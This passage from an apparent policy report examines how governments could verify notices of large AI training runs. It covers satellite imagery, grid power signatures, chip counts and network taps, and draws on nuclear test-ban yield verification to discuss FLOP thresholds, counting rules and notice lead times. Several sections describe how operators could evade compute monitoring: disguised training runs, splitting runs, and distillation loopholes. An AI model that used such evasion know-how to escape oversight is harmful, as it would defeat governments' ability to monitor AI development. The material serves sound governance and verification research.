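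As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because the group concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants could probably find more.

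The largest sites are also hard to keep secret because so many people build them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that about 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Even with vetting, a company can hardly expect that many builders from several firms to all keep quiet.

Satellite images are most useful for checking claims about construction, and a training run inside a finished building offers nothing comparable to photograph. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists study found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from earlier that month, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".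 It had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for an initial phase. An outsider with inexpensive images could catch both discrepancies.

### Whether a site is busy

Satellite images sometimes show that a data centre is running. Many satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave a coloured smear. Cooling towers may also give off visible water vapour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies both clues to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 vapour was visible above the towers of one building but not above another, which had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were moving and cars stood outside, so the analysts judged that it had started operating.

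These observations are too infrequent to date a training run. The site's published timeline has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026. Running at a third of its theoretical speed, the whole site as it stood in August 2026 would take about 22 days to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this site's capacity at 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 would reach the threshold in about a day and a half if all its chips worked on one run at the same fraction of their peak speed. The most advanced runs are larger and take longer, but a run that legally counts as large could easily start and finish between two observations.

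Governments can take satellite pictures more often, and heat sensors may help. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests testing heat images from satellites such as HotSat-2 on working data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres. Such images might show more reliably whether a data centre is busy, but they would not show that it was training a model, because chips also get hot during inference.

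The size of a site also doesn't show what it will be used for. In September 2026, TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, where the whole project aims for power use on the scale of a gigawatt. People familiar with the project said DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Photographs of the buildings could not have revealed this, and the company could change its plans without altering the buildings.

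### Electricity supply and chip purchases

A large data centre's power supply leaves public records in some countries. In Memphis, the local utility announced in May 2025 that xAI's Colossus site was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. The Federation of American Scientists study could estimate the capacity of a new substation there by comparing its size with an older one's. Photographs from an aeroplane had already shown 35 gas turbines at the site, when xAI had permits for 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

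In this case, outsiders caught an undeclared activity, but they depended on American permits, a utility that shared information, and residents who could hire a plane. A foreign analyst studying a site in China would have much less information. Even full records of the site's electricity supply would show only the maximum power available. Monthly consumption would show whether the site was busy, but utilities do not usually publish that for individual customers.

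Analysts can add up the chips a company or country has bought and compare the total with the capacity of its known data centres. If a country has bought a million AI chips and its known data centres have room for 600,000, the other 400,000 must be in storage, in smaller sites or somewhere that analysts have missed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make the chips and the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

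Smuggling and undisclosed domestic production would make these totals inaccurate. The US government can demand sales records from American chipmakers, but it has to estimate how many chips Huawei makes. Purchases are also a poor guide to when a training run will happen, because a company may use the same chips for dozens of runs over several years without buying more.

### The rhythm of synchronised training

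Training differs from inference in a way that shows up in the electricity supply. In the usual method, each chip processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others and waits until all are ready for the next step. In a large cluster this cycle often takes about a second. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, a 2026 study of the risk to power grids, the chips run near full power while they calculate and drop almost to idle while they exchange results, so the cluster's total power rises and falls in a square wave.

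*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power during the exchange instead of a drop, but both studies find a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

Grid engineers study these swings because they could destabilise the electricity supply. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled how the swings might amplify oscillations across a wide area. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas reliability official who compared the loads of AI data centres to those of steel mills. Grid operators therefore have their own reasons to collect data that someone could use to detect training. When one synchronised job runs on several campuses, the same pattern of swings should appear at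 each campus's substations.

However, the grid operator is in the country where the training takes place, so it could pass its data to a domestic regulator fairly easily. A rival government would need a sharing agreement, a spy or a sensor of its own.

### How well a meter recognises training

A sensor close to the chips works best. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training, inference and other computation with 97 per cent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. But few governments would let a rival attach probes to individual chips.

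A meter on the cable that feeds the whole building is easier to imagine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Most of the simulated data centre's computing power went to one large job, either training or inference, while several small training jobs ran in the background. The rhythm of a real run's power use drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a tone as its frequency changes. In the simulation, with at least two readings a second, the technique recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised large training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

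At that rate, a data centre that only served users would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Inspectors would therefore have to look for a pattern over a longer time. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs under the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for the whole day. In small-scale tests, that disguise forced the operator to use roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result.

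This is the most encouraging technical result so far for a notification scheme. A meter that detected the rhythm would show roughly when a run started and stopped, so inspectors could compare those dates with the notice. But the result comes from a simulation, and nobody has yet confirmed it at a working data centre. Other machinery could also produce a similar rhythm, and somebody would have to install the meter and protect it from tampering.

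Counters on the chips are another source of evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses them to classify 152 jobs, 59 of which were training jobs disguised as something else. Kimpson and colleagues report that readings of this kind can identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but with only 43 to 87 per cent accuracy for the hardest disguised jobs. The operator controls the hardware that supplies the readings, so a distrustful rival would have little reason to rely on them.

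All these methods also depend on training continuing to look different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as the two grow more alike and as developers improve models by having them compute for longer when they answer. A meter might then miss the most important activity.

### Traffic between chips

The data passing between chips would be better evidence of a training run than power use. During training, chips have to exchange large numbers of parameter adjustments, while a model answering questions sends mainly text to the outside world.

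*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to prevent a large run. Inspectors would leave a group of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to everything else. The group could still serve users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the company's code, but inspectors must enter the building and keep watching the connections afterwards.

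A government could check notices without restricting anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices that copy the traffic between chips so that trusted computers can compare it with what the operator has declared. Engineers still have to design suitable taps or identify existing ones. This traffic is not visible from orbit, and without taps a foreign government could see it only by breaking into the network.

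Training spread over many smaller sites weakens every form of detection described here.

### What two verification studies conclude

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if one were determined to cheat. Inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Most other methods need years of research and development. An exception is a type of secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and can record what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

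Such an estimate depends on somebody doing the work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the broader design for these processors as early-stage.

Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to identify training from power use alone, but perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer simulations give more reason for optimism, at least for synchronised runs. Overall, Scher and Thiergart expect that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they had to do so very soon, if governments were strongly committed and the monitored country took part.

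Drawing on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

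Baker and colleagues give no date by which all this could be ready. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

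Both studies set a higher standard than a notice requires. Baker and colleagues want to establish which models, data and code a developer used, so that others can test them. The recipient of a notice mainly needs to know whether a large run is taking place at the stated site and time. That is easier to check, and governments may be able to do it with power meters before they can verify anything more ambitious.

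The nuclear precedent suggests that testing of monitoring methods should begin before governments negotiate. Daley recalls that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's monitoring system. He thinks governments and AI companies need much shorter cycles. They also need methods that detect a run quickly, because a warning comes too late once the developer has finished and copied the model.

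### Which parts of a notice outsiders could check today

The location is the easiest part of a notice to check. A recent high-resolution image is usually enough to confirm that a large data centre stands where the notice places it and to estimate its power. Confirming that the announced run will take place there is much harder, because AI companies often rent capacity from others and, as Epoch AI points out, the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

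Outsiders can check the start date of a training run only in special cases. If a notice gives March as the start date and the building has no roof in April, the date was wrong. If the cooling fans have not moved for weeks, a large run is probably not under way. But at a data centre that has already been busy for a year, satellite images would show the same moving fans and vapour the day before a run started as the day after.

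Outsiders can calculate the maximum number of operations a site could perform in a given time. On Epoch AI's figures, the Horinger site could perform at most about 4 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, so a notice of 10^27 operations there in a month would be false unless the estimate of its chips was badly wrong. Any figure below the maximum would be possible, including zero. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the energy used per operation varies widely, so even a perfect power meter would not narrow the range much.

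A rival relying on public evidence would probably miss an unannounced training run at a data centre it already knew about, since the operator could switch the chips from serving users to training without changing anything visible from outside. Intelligence agencies may have sources that would reveal the run, but nobody can design a public agreement around those. To find unannounced runs, a government can order companies in its own country to install meters, but it would have to persuade a rival to accept them.

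## Whether a compute threshold can be measured as explosive yield was

A government that could see every training run in a rival's data centres would still have to work out which were large enough to need a notice. Estimating size was the difficult part of monitoring nuclear tests. A conference paper from the period, *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, divides monitoring into detecting a tremor, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, the first two were easy, but estimating yield had been "remarkably contentious".

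AI developers can count their own computation fairly well, but outsiders cannot easily check the count. The same number of operations also produces a more capable model as methods improve.

### From a tremor to a number of kilotons

To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the size of a particular wave on a recording and correct it for distance and for conditions at the station. This gives them a magnitude, which they convert to kilotons using a curve drawn from explosions of known size. The scale is logarithmic, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. For the Soviet test area at Shagan River, in Kazakhstan, *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives this relationship:

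magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

On that curve, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 6.20. If seismologists read it as 6.30, they will calculate a yield of about 200 kilotons and may suspect a violation.

For years American analysts used the wrong curve to estimate the yield of Soviet tests from seismic magnitude. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, explains that the original curve came from American and French tests and suited the Nevada test site. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of an explosion. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves strongly, so the same bomb produced a higher magnitude there. If the difference were 0.3 magnitude units, for example, analysts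 who ignored it would mistake a 150-kiloton Soviet test for one of about 360 kilotons.

This kind of error biases every estimate in the same direction. Estimates also scatter at random. The Office of Technology Assessment expresses the uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 2 means that the true yield will lie between half and twice the best estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range for a best estimate of 150 kilotons |
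|---|---|---|
| Seismic method that US officials cited in 1986 | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several newer seismic methods combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or a cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Combining methods reduces random error, since independent errors partly cancel. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, give a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. But combining methods does not remove a bias they share. To remove it, seismologists had to calibrate the site by recording explosions there whose yields they knew from another source.

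### The accusation of 1987

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment examined the yield estimates for more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 and found that about ten, depending on the method, had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit.

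Both results are what one would expect from two countries that often tested close to the limit and stayed within it. If a country explodes many devices of exactly 150 kilotons, about half the measurements will be slightly above 150 and half slightly below. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for the geology.

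The statistics cannot prove that every Soviet test stayed at or below 150 kilotons, but they do show that cheating would have been a poor gamble, because a cheating country cannot control whether random error raises or lowers the yield estimate. If the factor of uncertainty is 2 and analysts treat any estimate above 300 kilotons as clear proof, a country that tests at 200 kilotons has about a one in eight chance of exposure each time. Over five such tests, it has a roughly even chance of being exposed at least once.

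The Senate still declined to approve the treaty, partly because this error made senators doubt that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

### Measuring beside the explosion

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for hydrodynamic measurement, which records the shock wave in the rock next to the bomb instead of tremors thousands of kilometres away. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that the larger the yield, the faster the shock wave moves at first.

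For the American version, CORRTEX, engineers drilled a second hole parallel to the weapon's hole and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the weapon exploded, the shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable, starting at the point nearest the explosion and continuing along its length. Instruments at the surface recorded how fast the intact part of the cable shortened. Analysts calculated the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

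The State Department put CORRTEX's factor of uncertainty at 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. Using it required the host to announce each test beforehand and admit foreign staff with their equipment. CORRTEX could not measure a secret test, because inspectors had to know about the explosion in advance to lower a cable beside it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could become about as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and that CORRTEX could supply the known yields for the calibration. Foreign inspectors would then not have to attend every test.

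The two governments opened new talks in November 1987 and soon agreed to try the equipment at each other's sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured an explosion on the other's territory. A Department of Energy records schedule describes the explosions as jointly conducted, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, which includes Shagan River. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one on 14 September. Both sides had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

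Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used the Soviet explosion to check the seismic method. They applied previously derived curves to the magnitudes of two kinds of seismic wave and obtained a combined yield estimate of 113 kilotons, well inside the planned range. If the factor of uncertainty was 1.3, the true yield lay between 87 and 147 kilotons, with the upper end just under the treaty limit. With a factor of 1.5, the upper end would be 170 kilotons, and a suspicious official could still have objected that the test might have exceeded the limit.

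In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of some earlier explosions, which allowed a further check. The Azgir and Shagan River study added these yields to its data, and the curve hardly changed. The seismologists who had defended the corrected estimates seem to have been right, though by then the dispute had lasted more than a decade.

AI researchers could use the same procedure. American and Chinese engineers might carry out a training run of agreed size at one site in each country, with meters attached, and compare the readings with the known computation. Measurements that both sides had watched each other make would then replace some of the argument about simulated meters. They would not calibrate every data centre, because the energy used per operation depends on the chips and the software.

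### Two ways to count the operations

A developer can count training FLOP from the design of the model or from the hardware.

The count from the design uses the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. For every token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

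training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the hardware count, the developer multiplies what the chips could do by the share of it that they actually did:

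training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the developer trains the same model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that peak. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reaches a total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations after 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days.

Both counts can be wrong. If utilisation was actually 42 per cent, the hardware total becomes 1.008 × 10^26 and crosses the American threshold. Chipmakers also quote several peak speeds, often twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so using the wrong one can double the result. If a fault forces the cluster to repeat a day's work, the hardware count may rise even though the repeated work adds no further training.

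The European Commission's guidelines let a company use either method and allow an error of 30 per cent. For the run above, this gives a range from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The whole range is above the Commission's threshold of 10^25, so the error would not affect whether the run counts. But if American officials allowed the same margin with a threshold of 10^26, they could not tell from the estimate whether the run exceeded it.

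The 30 per cent margin happens to be close to the factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, but CORRTEX let a foreign team measure someone else's explosion that accurately, while the 30 per cent is how accurately a company is expected to know the compute used in its own run. Rivals currently cannot measure that compute with comparable accuracy, since satellite images and chip counts give them only an upper limit.

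Negotiators can reduce the problems this uncertainty causes by requiring notice well below the size that worries them. The 1990 protocol required notice from 35 kilotons, so a wrong estimate near 35 could cause a dispute over whether notice was required, but not over whether a test had broken the 150-kiloton cap. If governments want notice of every run above 10^26 and accept errors of 30 per cent, they could set the threshold at 7.5 × 10^25. The developer in the example would then have to give notice whichever utilisation figure was correct.

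### What counts as one test, or one run

A size limit gives people a reason to divide a large activity into smaller ones. The 1990 protocol addressed this by defining a test as either one explosion or several inside a circle two kilometres across, all within 0.1 seconds, with their yields added together. Two 100-kiloton devices fired a kilometre and 0.05 seconds apart therefore counted as one forbidden test of 200 kilotons, but they counted as two lawful tests if the second went off a minute later.

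This rule was workable partly because a country gained little by splitting a test. Two 100-kiloton explosions do not show whether a 200-kiloton weapon works. A developer, however, loses very little by stopping a training run halfway, because it can save the parameters and resume the next month in another building. A rule for training runs based on place and time would therefore be easy to avoid, and even companies not trying to avoid it would split their runs for ordinary engineering reasons.

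It makes more sense to count computation by following a model's parameters through successive stages of training. Under California's SB 53, a developer counts the computation for the original training and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU guidelines treat everything the same company does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of one model's life cycle. The EU AI Act also counts other work intended to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI.

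| Activity | If the rule used place and time | If the rule followed the parameters | EU approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted, unless split between sites or dates | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Missed if done later or elsewhere | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Missed if another cluster does it | Missed | Counted |
| Distillation | Teacher's work usually missed | Teacher's work missed | Teacher's answers count as synthetic data; the Act does not list the teacher's own training |
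| Later modification | Missed | Counted | Counted for the same company; another company normally takes on duties only above a third of the original computation |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, can easily push a run over a threshold. Suppose the model in the example generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on half of them. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training takes 1.2 × 10^25. The total rises from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.16 × 10^26, and a developer that counted only pre-training would not have given notice.

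Distillation causes more trouble. A developer has a large model, the teacher, produce answers, then trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. If the student has 10^11 parameters and learns from 10^13 tokens, its training uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If the teacher has 2 × 10^12 active parameters, producing those tokens takes another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to more than four times the threshold. A developer who buys the answers from another company may not know how large the teacher is, and so cannot calculate the total. The total also leaves out the FLOP used to train the teacher, although the student benefits from that training too.

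Later modification by other companies leaves a different gap. For example, three companies might in turn improve a published model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, each using 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30 per cent of the original. None would pass the one-third mark, so normally none would become responsible for the model in the EU, even though its training would now total 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule like the nuclear one would count that total, just as it would count all the charges in one hole together.

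A workable definition for notice would probably count all the compute used to train one set of parameters, including reinforcement learning, and require companies to report data generated by other models separately, though they could give a rough figure for it. This definition would be less exact than the nuclear one, and companies would sometimes have to send notice partway through a model's development, when a new stage of training took the total over the threshold.

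### A kiloton stays the same size

Yield was directly relevant to what governments feared. A country could not test a 500-kiloton warhead at full yield under a 150-kiloton limit, and the energy in a kiloton did not change between 1974 and 1990. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that the test treaties had not prevented either country from developing new kinds of warhead.

FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, and the same amount of computation produces better models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years at the eight-month rate, and in almost four years at the slow end of the range. At the eight-month rate, a model that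 needed 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have needed about 10^25 by early 2026. The estimate rests on models released up to 2023, so it is a rough guide to the present.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI does more of the research. He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

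The disclosure makes Anthropic look good, since it suggests that the company gets more from its chips than its rivals do. It is also the most direct evidence so far that a notice rule at 10^26 would miss important runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov noted in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26. So the threshold may still catch the largest runs while missing others nearly as large.

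Nobody has a reliable public count of models above 10^26, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi's forecast of tens more this year suggests that the total has since grown a good deal.

Training FLOP also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Developers can often get better results by letting a model reason at length or try a problem many times. At two operations per parameter per token, the model in the worked example uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the training run. A user can therefore get noticeably better results from a model with computation that no training threshold would register.

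### Other quantities that could trigger a notice

One remedy is to tie the threshold to performance. Early versions of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that its developer expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the second test was meant to account for better algorithms. It would have kept the standard fixed at 2024 performance, much as a kiloton is fixed. But developers would have had to predict how well a model would perform, and an honest prediction could have been too low. Inspectors can measure a bomb's yield with a cable placed beside it, but they have no equivalent for checking such a prediction. Legislators removed the performance test in mid-2024, and the bill they passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a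 cost above 100 million dollars.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On 22 November 2026 he published OpenAI's loss figures and suggested that AI companies agree on a limit until they can monitor and understand their models well enough, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic published its own figures about two weeks later, including figures for three unreleased models.

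Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it falls when a better algorithm produces a better model from the same chips. But companies would have to test their models on the same text for their losses to be comparable, and loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Loss is also better suited to a limit than to advance notice. A company can decide in March how many chips to use in June, but it learns the loss only as the model trains, so the notice could contain at most a forecast.

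*Entity-based regulation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating companies according to their total annual spending on AI research or computation, with less weight on individual models. A company could not escape regulation by dividing a run into five parts or by distilling one model into another, since the annual total would include all of that spending. But annual spending can only identify who should give notice, not when, because a company that spends 2 billion dollars a year may start one large run in that time or twenty.

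### The dispute over 10^25

Despite these difficulties, most laws that define frontier models use training computation, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* observes. Developers can estimate it before they start, officials can compare the estimate with the threshold without testing the model, and the great majority of AI developers are spared any paperwork. LawAI, a legal research group, recommended compute thresholds to California as "an excellent initial filter", to be combined with exemptions and tests of what a model can do. It also wanted someone with the necessary expertise to be responsible for updating the thresholds.

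The evidence supports this modest claim. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP is very unlikely to be among the most dangerous in the world. The objections concern models near the threshold and changes over time, and both came up when Anthropic tried to have a lower threshold written into federal law.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level in California's law. To exclude small companies, Anthropic proposed covering only developers that also had more than 500 million dollars in annual AI revenue or more than 1 billion dollars in annual AI research spending. It conceded that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, suggested that a capability threshold might eventually make sense, and asked for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

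Anthropic then turned the ideas into a draft bill and gave it to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

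Advocates of AI safety attacked the bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that it would override state laws while never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive by 20 October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic’s head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

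Sacks discussed the threshold again on 30 November, arguing that large companies could bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones and that the rule would therefore help the companies already leading. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26, some frontier models are within a factor of ten of Anthropic's proposed line, and a threshold near 10^27 would exempt them. McCandlish expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

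Sacks's argument is stronger where he says "eventually". Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs 2 dollars an hour to rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs 14 million dollars, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. The financial tests in Anthropic's framework would exempt most such companies, but with a FLOP threshold alone, lawmakers would have to choose between raising it to spare start-ups and lowering it because dangerous models need less computation. Both pressures grow as chips and algorithms improve.

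Much of this dispute is about what a company must do once it crosses the threshold. Testing a model for catastrophic risks and hiring outside evaluators costs much more than sending a compute estimate to two significant figures, with dates and a location, so a notice rule can set a lower threshold than a rule that requires safety tests. The lower threshold would produce more notices, most of them about ordinary models. Within one country, officials could reduce the number by requiring notices only from companies above a certain level of spending. That filter would be less reliable between the United States and China, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its government is unlikely to publish its budget.

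## How far ahead a training run can be announced

A notice has to give the training run's date as well as its size, and the sender has to know that date early enough for the notice to be useful. AI companies can usually say a year or more ahead when a large new cluster will open, but probably only a month or two ahead when a particular run will start on it. They may not know how long the run will last until it is nearly over.

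Drilling fixed the rough date of a nuclear test. According to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, American testers chose a tentative location, reviewed its geology, and drilled a new hole if no existing one was suitable. As a rule of thumb, they buried the device at 400 feet times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, or about 2,100 feet for 150 kilotons. They based the depth on the highest yield the device could physically produce, so a finished hole also limited which devices it could safely hold. The exact day remained undecided much longer. The full study, *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, explains that one official, the Test Controller, decided when or whether to fire and held a safety planning meeting about a week before the test.

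An army fixes the date of an exercise when it books trains and training grounds and orders thousands of soldiers to move. Its planners already know most of the information a 42-day notice must include. A training run also needs heavy preparation, but most of that goes into the cluster, which the developer can then use for one run after another.

### Building the cluster

Lead times grow with the size of the investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent up to about $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. A new data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips takes one to two years, and a very large one takes two to three years.

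Some companies build much faster. xAI completed its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, so a 200-day notice of its opening would have been due 78 days before construction began. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports that xAI built in six months at its next site what had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Other projects take much longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures of up to 3.6 years from construction to operation.

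Outsiders get some warning even without a notice. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after builders finish its roof, because they still have to install the chips and the network. A satellite image of a newly finished roof therefore gives about five months' warning of a new cluster, though not of a run on an existing one.

### How long a large run lasts

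Take a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A developer that had to give 200 days' notice, as the 1990 nuclear protocol required, would wait almost seven times as long as the run lasted.

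The largest companies could finish such a run faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that its data centres hold the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the same utilisation, a tenth of those chips would need 17 days for 10^26 FLOP, and all of them would need less than two. OpenAI uses many of the chips to serve customers, and they are not all in one place, so the two-day figure is only a theoretical limit.

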